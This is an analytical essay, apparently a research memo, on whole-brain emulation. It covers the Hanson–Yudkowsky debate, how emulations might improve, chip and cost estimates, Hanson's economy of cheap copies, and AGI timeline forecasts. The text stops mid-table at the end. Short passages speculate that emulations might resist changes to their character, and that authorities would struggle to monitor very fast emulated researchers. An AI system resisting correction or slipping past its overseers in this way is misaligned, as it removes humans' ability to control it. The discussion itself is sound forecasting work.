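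In *Emulations Go Foom*, part of a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shulman, the economist Robin Hanson expected engineers to try many shortcuts in the software while checking that the emulation stayed sane. He thought they would easily reduce the computing it needed by several powers of ten, and that further savings would then become hard to find. This is plausible if the first emulations include far too much detail, such as the small molecules in every neuron.

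Yudkowsky noticed a problem in Hanson's forecast: anyone who could make an emulated mind a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad could probably also make it more intelligent. Before noticing this, he had been about to dismiss emulations as people made of silicon who would do the same things faster. He also thought it would take superhuman intelligence to modify their brains.

Whether he is right depends on how engineers simplify the emulation. They might discover that they can leave out most of the molecules because the neurons fire the same way without them. They would learn nothing from that about how to improve a mathematician. If instead they worked out what a group of neurons calculates and replaced the group with a short program, they would understand part of the design and could start to improve it.

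Testing would be slow, because a fault in someone's mood or judgement may take months to appear. The emulation being tested might also be a person. Yudkowsky thought Hanson's experiments would amount to torture and murder, while Hanson saw nothing obviously unethical about experimenting on a willing volunteer. Consent is complicated, because the volunteer agrees before the change, but the altered copy has to live with it. A copy that became severely depressed might want the experiment to stop, or might not want its owner to delete it and start again.

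### Speed and numbers

An emulation that can't easily improve might still lead to something beyond human level. There are four ways this could happen.

| Way past human level | What gets better | Does the emulation become more intelligent? | What the next gain depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster hardware | Speed of thought | No | Better chips |
| Many copies working together | Output of the group | No | More chips and better organisation |
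| Altering the emulation | The mind itself | Yes | The altered mind's skill at making changes |
| Ordinary AI research | Trained AI | No | The new AI's skill at research |

Self-improvement in the strict sense means that a mind makes itself more intelligent, and only altering the emulation does that.

An accountant running a thousand times faster than normal would experience a year in less than nine hours, but she would still misunderstand the tax rules she misunderstood before. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate for this reason. In practice they are harder to separate, since people make fewer mistakes when they have time to check their work. But time doesn't make up for every lack of ability. A weak chess player with a month to think about each move would probably still lose to a grandmaster.

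Copies could work together like the staff of a laboratory, solving problems that none of them could solve alone. They would have some advantages over ordinary staff. Salamon suggests saving an emulation when it is most productive and returning it to that state whenever it gets tired. Shulman expects owners to educate one emulation at very high speed and then copy the graduate. At a thousand times normal speed, ten years of study would take less than four days, so a firm could soon have staff each qualified in law, chemistry and engineering.

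Such a staff could be more useful than any existing company even if no member were more intelligent than the original. We also don't know how much an emulated brain could learn before its memory or sanity suffered, because nobody has studied for 500 years. Yudkowsky expected emulations of clever, pleasant people to go slowly insane, all in the same way. Restoring them to an earlier state would cure them but erase everything they had learned since.

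Running emulated brains faster or making more copies of them would not make them more intelligent. If a firm doubled its copies of an emulated accountant, it would have twice as many accountants, but they would be no better at designing their successors.

### Editing a mind by trial and error

The forum essay *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* disagrees that emulations would be hard to improve. It argues that they would be so easy to change that they would hardly exist as true emulations before people modified them. Neuroscientists can stimulate only a few places in a living brain, but engineers could make any neuron in an emulation fire at any moment or change the number of receptors on its surface, and one short program could run billions of such experiments. Engineers could also add brain tissue, which surgeons can hardly attempt because the new cells would need a blood supply and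 long fibres running through the rest of the brain.

Employers would have strong reasons to use these powers, because they would want workers who concentrated better, enjoyed their tasks and had direct links to other software. After enough changes, the workers would be emulations only in the sense that their design began with a human brain. The essay calls such workers "neuromorphic", meaning modelled on the brain without being a copy of one.

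Experiments on emulations would be not only cheap but also better controlled than drug trials. A laboratory could start an altered and an unaltered copy from the same state and give them the same task, so it could detect much smaller effects than a drug trial can. Salamon points out that brains evolved through trial and error, without anyone understanding the variations, and that people could improve emulations the same way. A successful variation could then replace every existing copy.

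To estimate roughly what such a search might involve, suppose that one change in a thousand makes an emulation 1% better at its work, and that each change takes six months of the emulation's own time to test. Doubling its ability would take 70 successful changes, and therefore about 70,000 tests. If the emulations ran 100 times faster than people and the laboratory tested a thousand at once, the search could finish in about four months. It would need as much computing power as 100,000 emulations running at normal speed. The emulations being tested would live through a total of 35,000 years, mostly with changes that harmed them or did nothing.

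Trial and error might improve an emulated brain even if nobody understood its design, but it would require enormous computing power and a willingness to treat very badly a great many emulations that might be people. Success would also depend on the changes continuing to add up. Two changes that each help alone might cause seizures together, and helpful changes might become rarer as the search went on.

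Improvements that are quick to test would come much sooner than others. A laboratory could test in an afternoon whether a change helps an emulation concentrate. Testing whether the change makes it better at choosing research problems, which matters more for an intelligence explosion, might take years of the emulation's time. Early changes would therefore probably produce tireless and contented workers of roughly human intelligence.

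There might also be no easy way to improve on the human brain. Chalmers mentions the possibility that human intelligence is a local maximum, where any small change would make it worse, but doesn't think this very likely. People differ greatly in ability although their brains have the same basic design, so small differences can clearly matter. But an owner would probably start by copying an exceptional person, who already has many of the helpful differences. Any further improvement would have to come from changes not found in any living person.

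### Emulations that do AI research

Emulated researchers could build better AI through ordinary research, without modifying their own brains. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so a world with human-level emulations would not be stable. It would last only until researchers built another kind of AI or stopped the research.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected programming an AI by hand to be very hard, but thought a society made rich by emulations might manage it. Shulman asked him to imagine emulations that studied the subject for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than people. In a month, these copies would do about 83 million years of research. They could also study and experiment on working emulations of human brains, which no AI researcher has had.

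The 83 million years would be less productive than they sound. Salamon observes that computers seem slower to a mind that runs faster. To an emulation thinking a thousand times faster than a person, a three-month training run would seem to last 250 years. The million copies would also compete with their own experiments for chips, so Shulman's month would probably be enough only if progress in AI depended mostly on ideas.

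Emulations could also work on emulation software. Shulman described this with a simple model in which the research done each year is

*h* × *e*,

where *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research raises *e*, so the same hardware runs more researchers, and they do more research. Shulman concluded that a project with enough hardware would set off an explosion. A government might supply it by handing over much of its country's computing capacity.

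The amount of hardware matters less than this suggests. The feedback is the same as in AI research, and progress accelerates only if *r*, which measures the feedback's strength, is above 1. Ten times as much hardware would make each doubling of *e* take a tenth as long, but progress would still slow down if *r* were below 1. The process also lets emulations run on less computing power without making them more intelligent. Once engineers had removed all the unnecessary detail, they would have to redesign the mind itself to save much more computing power.

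Hanson had a different, economic objection. A firm that is good at making emulations isn't necessarily good at making cheaper ones, and it can't hire out the emulations it uses for research. Yudkowsky replied that the firm with the cheapest emulations would also get the cheapest research. Both points seem right. A firm that uses its emulations for research gives up the wages they could earn, but it would still do so if it expected the research to be worth more.

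Chalmers accepts that emulation would not produce AI+ without help from another method, but he doesn't think this would delay superintelligence for long. If the first human-level AI were an emulation, he expects it to help greatly in finding an extendible method. Engineers could copy a brain by brute force and develop the theory afterwards by experimenting on the copy.

On this route, the emulated researchers would build a superintelligence without becoming more intelligent themselves. The new AI might then begin recursive self-improvement. For everyone outside the laboratory, the result would be much the same as if the emulations had improved themselves.

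### Building the brain's learning method without the copy

Researchers might not need to finish an emulation to get this help. According to Salamon, an emulation requires computer hardware, brain images and computational neuroscience, which provides the rules for interpreting the images. All three could also speed up brain-like AI, which learns as a brain does but doesn't copy any particular person.

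To master a new job, an emulation needs the rules for learning, which are the part of functionalization most likely to spill over. Anyone who had these rules could apply them to a simulated brain with no memories and teach it from the beginning. This method would be extendible, because they could add neurons, improve the lessons or adjust the rules, and then train the brain again.

Brain scans probably reveal less about how the brain learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues that a wiring map shows what an animal has learned but not how it learned it. Byrnes also doubts that anyone could run a useful emulation without understanding the brain. A program that simulated the physics of every transistor in Pong, a simple video game from 1972, would run too slowly even on the fastest modern computer. Console emulators copy only the logic of the circuits. If brains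 are similar, the work needed to make an emulation fast enough to be useful would also reveal how the brain learns.

Sceptics can point out that detailed knowledge doesn't always bring understanding. AI researchers can inspect every number in a language model and still can't fully explain how it reasons. But this example gives the sceptics only limited support, because researchers have kept building better models by using methods that work, even without that explanation.

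Byrnes expects progress to be extremely fast once somebody works out the brain's learning algorithm. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, which Byrnes thinks all run much the same learning algorithm. The instructions for building the brain fit in the genome, so the algorithm can't be enormously complicated. Byrnes estimates that going from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and no more than about two calendar years. A single gaming chip might be enough to train such an AI to human level.

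Developers could improve the first successful system without recursive self-improvement by giving it more simulated neurons, running it faster, and letting copies share what they learned. These changes are simple if the developers control the whole learning process, but very difficult if they have only a finished adult brain.

Critics doubt the last part of the work would be so short. Language models also have a simple core, which an expert could describe in about 30 pages, yet they took many years and a lot of money to develop. Evolution built the human brain in many small steps, each of them useful, so developers would probably have weaker versions first and combine them with existing AI. Byrnes replies that an incomplete version might only do things language models can already do, so hardly anyone would notice it until it was nearly finished.

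From the history of Go programs, critics roughly estimate that a system would need 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human level to far above the best player. If the first brain-like AI filled the largest data centre in the world, and available computing power doubled every ten months, that increase would take four to seven years without better software. If it ran on one gaming chip, its makers could buy 300 of them immediately. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how efficient the first working version would be. Critics think it might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain.

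The events of 2026 weaken part of Byrnes's case. In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain tools for researchers and never become independent researchers, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that may simply be hard to solve. Claude proved it in November 2026, with guidance from a mathematician at Anthropic. So developers may need the brain's method less than Byrnes supposed. But the brain still learns from far less material. By adulthood a person has heard perhaps a few hundred million words, while large language models train on more than ten trillion. An emulation project might discover a method that closes some of that gap, and even a partial improvement would be very valuable.

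### When emulated minds would stay at human level

Hanson's scenario assumed that emulated minds would remain the most capable minds, since it included no other form of machine intelligence. By December 2026 that was a large assumption. For it to hold, trained AI would have to stall before it matched people at ordinary work, or governments would have to stop companies from developing it further.

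The emulations' makers would also have to succeed without revealing how the brain learns. This could happen if the rules for individual synapses worked only in a mature brain, so that a blank network using the same rules never learned to think. It could also happen if one secretive project did nearly all the work. But a project large enough to scan and run a human brain would employ thousands of people, and some of them would eventually take their knowledge to other jobs.

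Emulated brains would remain unimproved only if attempts to alter them failed or remained forbidden. A ban might have public support, since most of the experiments would harm someone who seemed to be a person. The emulations themselves might resist changes that threatened their character. Their employers would press for changes, because even a 10% gain in concentration would be worth a great deal across a million copies.

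Finally, the emulations' own AI research would have to fail to produce superintelligence, either because the improvements became too small or because somebody prevented the work. Emulations need large computers, which authorities could monitor more easily than a few people with laptops. But the authorities would still have to understand what very fast researchers were doing inside those computers, and would probably need other emulations to supervise those researchers.

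These conditions would have to last much longer for the emulations than for everyone else. Salamon gives the example of a country that develops emulations four years before its rivals and runs them a thousand times faster than people, which gives its researchers 4,000 years. They could spend that time making AI safe, but one of them might also discover how to build a better mind. If emulations instead ran at normal speed and in small numbers, they might stay at human level for decades, because they would add little to the research that people and trained AI were already doing.

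## What emulated minds would cost and what they would do to an economy

Emulated minds could transform an economy even if they never improved, but only if there were a great many of them. Their number depends mainly on the cost of running one, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at current prices. These figures are rough, but readers can check each step of the calculations in the memo's appendices, most of which Claude wrote.

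### Why one mind would need 20,000 chips

The memo measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. It starts with a fairly detailed model of a brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, updated 10,000 times a second. The calculations alone would take about 200,000 chips, but fetching the numbers for every synapse from memory at every update would raise the total to between 400,000 and a million.

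Neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average, so more than 99.9% of the updates to a synapse are wasted because no signal has arrived. A better program would update each synapse only when a signal arrived, calculating in one step how far it had changed since the last one. The memo estimates that this would make the simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and that storing numbers with fewer digits would double the speed again. About 5,000 chips could then do the arithmetic.

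The chips still have to hold the brain, however, and a silent synapse takes up as much memory as a busy one. Recording a synapse's connections, strength and recent history takes about 20 bytes, so the whole brain needs

170 trillion synapses × 20 bytes = 3,400 terabytes.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one brain would fill about 40,000 chips. The memo's central estimate of 20,000 assumes that engineers could also delete many of the weakest synapses without changing the person, and its lowest estimate of 10,000 assumes they could delete most of them. Nobody has tested this in a detailed simulation, so even the central estimate is somewhat optimistic. Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. The chips would also use up to 14 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a brain.

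A computer designed for emulation could be cheaper, because emulation would leave most of these chips' arithmetic capacity unused. It would have much more memory per unit of computing power.

### How fast it could run

An emulation on 20,000 chips could think up to about five times as fast as a person. All the chips have to finish one update before any can start the next, because a neuron on one chip may have sent a signal to a neuron on another. To match a person's speed, they have to finish each update within 100 microseconds. Each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them.

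At five times normal speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each update, which leaves nine for exchanging signals after the calculations. At ten times normal speed, they have only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculations. Spreading the brain over more chips would help but raise the price. At 100 times normal speed, each update must finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return, so even an unlimited number of chips would not be enough.

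Even five times normal speed is far beyond anything engineers have achieved. The Fudan team's human-sized simulation used simpler neurons and still ran 600 times more slowly than that. Many scenarios for emulated researchers assume much higher speeds. To fit a hundred years of study into eight hours, Shulman's researchers would have to think roughly 110,000 times as fast as people. At five times normal speed, their studies would take 20 years.

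Up to the limit, extra speed costs very little. As AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. Since memory determines the number of chips here, the $40,000 buys one to five hours of the emulation's thought, depending on its speed. Each of those hours would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the roughly $200 an hour that a senior office worker costs.

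These prices assume that the emulation works all the time. If it worked 40 hours a week and spent the rest sleeping and relaxing, each hour of work would cost about four times as much. Trained AI is far cheaper, because the same 20,000 chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

### From 2,000 minds to 40 million

The memo uses a forecast that the world would have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Together, they could run about 2,000 emulations, which at top speed would do the work of some 10,000 people. Renting all the chips would cost $80 million an hour, or $700 billion a year. A project with 1% of the world's chips could run about 20 emulations.

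The answer is very different if a machine can do the brain's work without copying its parts. In Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how much computing a machine would need to do any intellectual task a person can. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not to be enough, with the right software. He considered figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and a need for more than 10²¹ unlikely. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the kind of arithmetic AI models use.

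| Computing needed for one mind | Chips per mind | Minds on 40 million chips | Cost of an hour's thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation at normal speed | 20,000 | 2,000 | $40,000 |
| Emulation at five times normal speed | 20,000 | 2,000, doing the work of 10,000 | $8,000 |
| 10¹⁷ operations a second | 100 | 400,000 | $200 |
| 10¹⁵ operations a second | 1 | 40 million | $2 |
| 10¹³ operations a second | 0.01 | 4 billion | 2 cents |

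With Carlsmith's central figure, the chips that could run 2,000 emulations could run 40 million minds. But the lower rows of the table probably don't apply to an emulation of a particular person. Carlsmith estimated how much computation it would take to match human performance by any method, and assumed that the machine would have enough memory. An H100 holding a whole brain would have less than a hundredth of a bit of memory for each synapse. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better evidence of how cheap trained AI could become than of what an emulated person would cost.

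Engineers might reduce the price by training a much smaller neural network to imitate an emulation, a method called distillation. The memo suggests this could work for the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but it is much less clear that it could capture how a person's memories and beliefs develop over years. The engineers would have to run the full emulation for a long time to produce training examples, at about $70 million for each year of its life. The smaller network might also resemble the original person only in the situations those examples covered.

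### Hanson's economy of cheap copies

Robin Hanson has spent decades working out what would happen if emulations were cheap. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) begins with an emulated contract lawyer who is offered a loan to pay for a copy of herself. The copy would have all her skills but would have to find its own job and repay the loan. Suppose lawyers earn $100 an hour, and the copy would pay $10 an hour for its computer and $5 towards the loan. It would have $85 left, so the lawyer might well decide that the copy's life would be worth living. The copy could then make the same calculation about another copy.

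Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so their pay falls. Copying stops only when pay is close to the lowest wage that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. Even if most emulated lawyers refused to copy themselves, the result would be the same, because copies of a few willing ones could fill all the jobs. There would be more contract lawyers than before, but a large share would be copies of one person, and many human lawyers would have lost their work.

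In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson described the wage that would result. It has three parts:

wage = cost of running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra pay attracts a second competitor.

The training cost per copy would be tiny. If the hardware costs $10 an hour and legal training takes 10,000 hours, training one emulation costs $100,000. Split among a million copies, that is 10 cents each for an entire career, whereas a human lawyer has to earn back the full cost of law school.

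Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware once emulations of a thousand people are competing for jobs. The emulated population would grow as fast as factories could build computers. Most emulations would work long hours in virtual offices. A worker might begin the day by making several copies of itself, each of which would do one task and then end or retire. Hanson estimates that using these short-lived copies would cut the cost of a task to between a third and a half of what it would otherwise be. Emulations would earn little more than their upkeep, but they need not feel hunger or physical pain. Investors would prefer to lend to those who were capable and content with very little, so most of the population would soon be like that.

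Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AGI in general but does not predict an immediate fall in wages. Fast enough technological progress could make labour more valuable and keep wages steady or even rising for a time. In the long run, progress is likely to slow and land and energy are likely to become scarce, which would make high wages hard to sustain.

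Ordinary people could still become richer if they owned enough of the economy. In one of Hanson's models, wages halve every two years while total output doubles every 18 months. After ten years, someone who had earned $50,000 a year from a job and $5,000 from savings would earn about $1,600 from the job and, if the savings were still the same fraction of the world's capital, about $500,000 from the savings. Someone with no savings would have only the $1,600. Hanson therefore advised readers in 1994 to save more and spread their investments, and suggested that governments tax emulations and give the money to people who would otherwise lose. In a later debate with James Hughes, Hanson pointed out that, if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

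### Would output double in weeks?

The model behind those figures comes from Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Its growth rate is

growth = (*a* + α × *n* + γ × *p*) / (1 − β − γ).

Here *a* is the yearly improvement in general technology (1%), *n* is human population growth (1.5%), and *p* is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35% a year, continuously compounded, which halves them every two years). The Greek letters measure how much output depends on human labour (α = 0.25), computers (γ = 0.02) and all other capital (β = 0.5). With these numbers, growth is 2.07% / 0.48, or 4.3% a year.

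When computers can do every job, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ, and the growth rate becomes 10.4% / 0.23, or 45% a year. A quarter of the economy that used to depend on slow population growth now depends on computers, which get much cheaper every year. Changing one assumption at a time shows that these falling prices cause almost all of the rise in growth.

| Assumption | Time for output to double |
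|---|---|
| People do all the jobs that need human intelligence | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 18 months |
| Machines can do most jobs, but customers insist on people for some | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job, but computer prices halve only every four years | 34 months |
| Machines can do every job, but computer prices stop falling | 16 years |

Hanson considered these assumptions conservative, partly because the model leaves out any tendency for technology to improve faster as output grows. But the model also favours rapid growth by assuming that factories can produce machines instantly and that nothing wears out. Its formula also sets σ, the elasticity of substitution, at 1, so a shortage of one input can't cap output.

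*The Age of Em* suggests that an economy of emulated minds would double every few weeks. Hanson bases this partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly on history. Output grew faster among farmers than among foragers, and faster still after the Industrial Revolution. If another jump of similar size follows, the economy would double in less than a month. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third. Hanson's growth paper cites an earlier projection from the same kind of data, which gave a median date of around 2025 for a move to doubling times of one or two years. That date has passed without any such change, although Hanson described the uncertainty as large.

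The argument from factories is stronger, but Binder's calculation, which also counted buildings, mines and power stations, gave a doubling time of about a year. Emulated workers would face the same delays as robots controlled by any other AI, so a doubling time of a year or two seems much more plausible than a few weeks.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), argues that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will always prevent output from doubling even annually, and that a claim of monthly doubling needs extraordinary evidence. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck could never be doubled within a year by any advance in technology. Caplan's claim that annual doubling will never happen does seem too strong, since it would have to hold for every future technology. But Hanson's scenario requires all the important bottlenecks to be overcome at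 about the same time.

Governments might also refuse to allow emulations. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Shulman asks whether governments would knowingly let private firms develop something that put nearly everyone out of work and upset the balance of power between countries. Hanson answers that firms and countries would adopt emulations for the same reason they adopt any cheaper technology. A country that banned them could fall behind its rivals, so a ban would probably have to be international to last.

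Caplan also fears violence. If emulations live through many generations during one human lifetime, even a small risk of war in each generation adds up. If that risk were 1% and emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, war within one human generation would be almost certain. At five times human speed, the risk would be about 5%. Hanson argues that short people don't kill tall people, although they could probably organise to do it. He thinks people and emulations would be less likely to fight if they lived together, shared the same laws and owed each other money.

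### Teams of identical copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that the most productive emulations would be willing to let their owner delete them. For each short job, a firm could run a copy of a worker's most alert state, as Salamon also suggests, and delete it an hour later. Shulman estimates this could multiply output severalfold on such tasks. Workers who feared deletion would try to avoid it, but members of a closely united team would accept it for the others' sake.

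Such a team, which Shulman calls a superorganism, could also improve its training by trial and error, keeping only the copies that learned best. It could test a saved copy's loyalty thoroughly and know that every new copy made from it would begin with the same loyalty. If the team discovered a better way to train workers, its members could keep the method to themselves and limit their own numbers, without needing a court to enforce a patent.

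In Hanson's economy, even a small advantage of this kind could be decisive, because investors would keep making copies until competition for computers had driven rents up to meet falling wages. Suppose an independent emulation earns $11 an hour and pays $10 for its hardware. If a team of copies is 20% more productive, it can pay $12 for the same hardware, and the independent emulation can no longer afford to run. Shulman expects teams to make up most of the population in an unregulated market.

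People might not need unusual values to join one. In a survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. But these philosophers were considering a single copy that carries on a life, whereas an emulation facing deletion after an hour's work would have to identify with copies that don't share its last hour.

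Shulman's argument also applies to governments. A ruler could staff an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of one loyal person, replacing them often enough that none had time to change its mind. Copies could also help rival countries keep a treaty, since inspectors from both sides could live inside a sealed computer and send out only short public messages.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that copies of the same worker would find it easier to cooperate but doubts that their teams would grow very large. Copies that spend years at different jobs learn different things, and nobody may know how to merge what they learned into one mind. A team that keeps returning to the same saved copy would therefore have fewer specialists and fewer new ideas. Contracts could also provide many of the same benefits. For example, an emulation could agree before copying itself that each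 copy would receive a certain amount of money and stop when the money ran out.

Hanson's objection is convincing for work that depends on long experience, such as running a company. It is weaker for short, repetitive jobs, where a fresh copy needs to remember very little. Even there, Shulman's method would lower the price only modestly at first. If it tripled output, the cheapest emulation would still cost 13 times as much as a person.

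### The break-even price

None of this can begin while an emulation costs more than it earns. At 2026 prices, an emulated office worker running at top speed would do $1,000 worth of work an hour on hardware that costs $40,000 an hour. Nobody would lend money for a copy, so the number of emulations would not grow and human wages would not fall. In the 2008 debate, Hanson expected a project to start selling emulations once they cost well below the wages of some profession, after allowing for their speed.

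At $8,000 an hour, an emulation would cost as much as a person who earns $16 million for a 2,000-hour year. A few people already earn that much, including some chief executives and fund managers. The market for copies of them would be small, however, because a hundred copies of a star investor would all notice the same things.

The time it would take falling hardware prices alone to reach the wage of an ordinary senior worker is

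years = time for prices to halve × log₂(gap).

| How quickly prices fall | Gap of 40 times | Gap of 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| They halve every two years, as in Hanson's growth model | 11 years | 15 years |
| They fall tenfold every five years, within the range Sandberg and Bostrom assumed | 8 years | 12 years |
| They halve every four years | 21 years | 31 years |

So 10 to 15 years is a reasonable estimate if the old trends continue. It could take longer because it depends on the price of fast memory, which may fall more slowly than the price of arithmetic. Replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would take another five or six years at Hanson's rate. But computers will get cheaper whether or not anyone has scanned a brain, so if the first emulation arrived in the 2040s, it might be affordable from the start.

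Emulations would not transform the economy as soon as they broke even. If the world spent $700 billion a year on emulations at $200 an hour, they would do the work of fewer than two million full-time employees. To do a tenth of the world's work for the same money, they would have to cost about $1 an hour. But once a copy earned more than it cost, investors would have a reason to spend much more than $700 billion, and the copies' earnings could pay for new hardware. Hanson's account of falling wages and a growing population would then start to apply.

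The effect of emulated minds on the world therefore depends much more on their price than on whether they can improve themselves. Only a few rich laboratories would use a brilliant emulation at $8,000 an hour, while a copied accountant at $1 an hour would compete with almost every office worker on Earth. The most valuable research would be into running the same mind on less hardware. If computers get cheaper at Hanson's rate, storing a brain in a tenth of the memory would save almost seven years of waiting for prices to fall, even if no emulation became any cleverer.

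## Could emulated minds come first, and stay as they are?

Hanson's economy of copied workers would need time to develop. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that Hanson assumes emulation will arrive long before any other kind of AGI. Once emulation arrived, emulated workers would still have to become cheaper than people, and wages would have to settle at their new level, before anyone built a better machine.

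### When a human emulation might run

Schons expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first of a human brain in the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic. They depend on scientists first emulating the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly. The human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would probably be generic, and a copy of a particular person would come later.

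The forecast rests mainly on progress in mapping brains. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust thought a complete map of a mouse brain could take 17 years, and Schons now thinks five would be enough. Recording living brains has further to go. In the 1980s, electrodes could take about 1,000 measurements a second, from five neurons. Microscopes can now take about 20 million a second, from a million neurons, but following every neuron in a human brain would require 17 trillion a second. If recording kept improving at its average pace since the 1980s, it would reach a whole mouse brain in the early 2050s and a whole human brain around 2080. So Schons's dates probably require scientists to work out what neurons do from dead tissue, without recording them all.

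Forecasts for emulation have hardly moved in a decade. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* put the necessary technology very roughly at mid-century, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. In 2026 it is too early to judge that forecast, but the lack of a convincing emulation of a worm's brain is a bad sign. Experts never agreed that emulation was a promising route to human-level AI. In a survey that asked which approaches might contribute most, 46% of people at AGI conferences chose emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

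### When trained AI might match the best researchers

In November 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* brought its forecasts forward by years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows the work. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team and no AI. They also put the chance of AI that can do all office work existing before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

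Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They then extended AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line, which reaches the goal between July and September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gives late 2027, and extending the staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These results agree fairly well, but they are not really independent, because much of the data comes from one company.

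Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, and the real tasks that AI can reliably complete are much shorter. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's test results would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable records, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. Similar records from Anthropic could settle some of the disagreement.

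Other observers fall between these views. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is trying to build AGI, expects it in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that his colleague Shane Legg has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

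Larger panels expect AGI much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, if AGI arrives before 2100. Both groups see an 80% chance that it does, which implies roughly a 40% chance by mid-century. Under their strict definition, the AI must outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of tasks in every office occupation and cost no more than five times as much as a person, and most of the panel must agree that it is AGI.

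In the latest round of the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The forecast for machines being able to take over every occupation doesn't reach 50% until 2098. A machine that did every task better could presumably do every job, so the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

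### How earlier forecasts have done

The date researchers predict has moved earlier in every round, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came in the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which had 2,778 participants, so a few extreme answers can't explain it.

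Most forecasts of what AI could do by now underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since the progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months. In late 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Forecasters did better on the economy, as most correctly expected no large effect on output or employment yet.

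The panel that expects AGI around 2050 also underestimated the pace of AI progress this spring. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed in May, a new model had reached 3.1 hours. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that another group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skill were mostly accurate. Those forecasters were largely junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030.

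The *AI 2027* group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. At the end of 2025 the group moved superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave slightly earlier dates, and the jump to 2027 followed three months later. Forecasts that move by years within months could easily move back. Still, Todd reports that events have unfolded at 70% to 90% of the pace in the original scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

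| Forecast | Central date | What it rests on |
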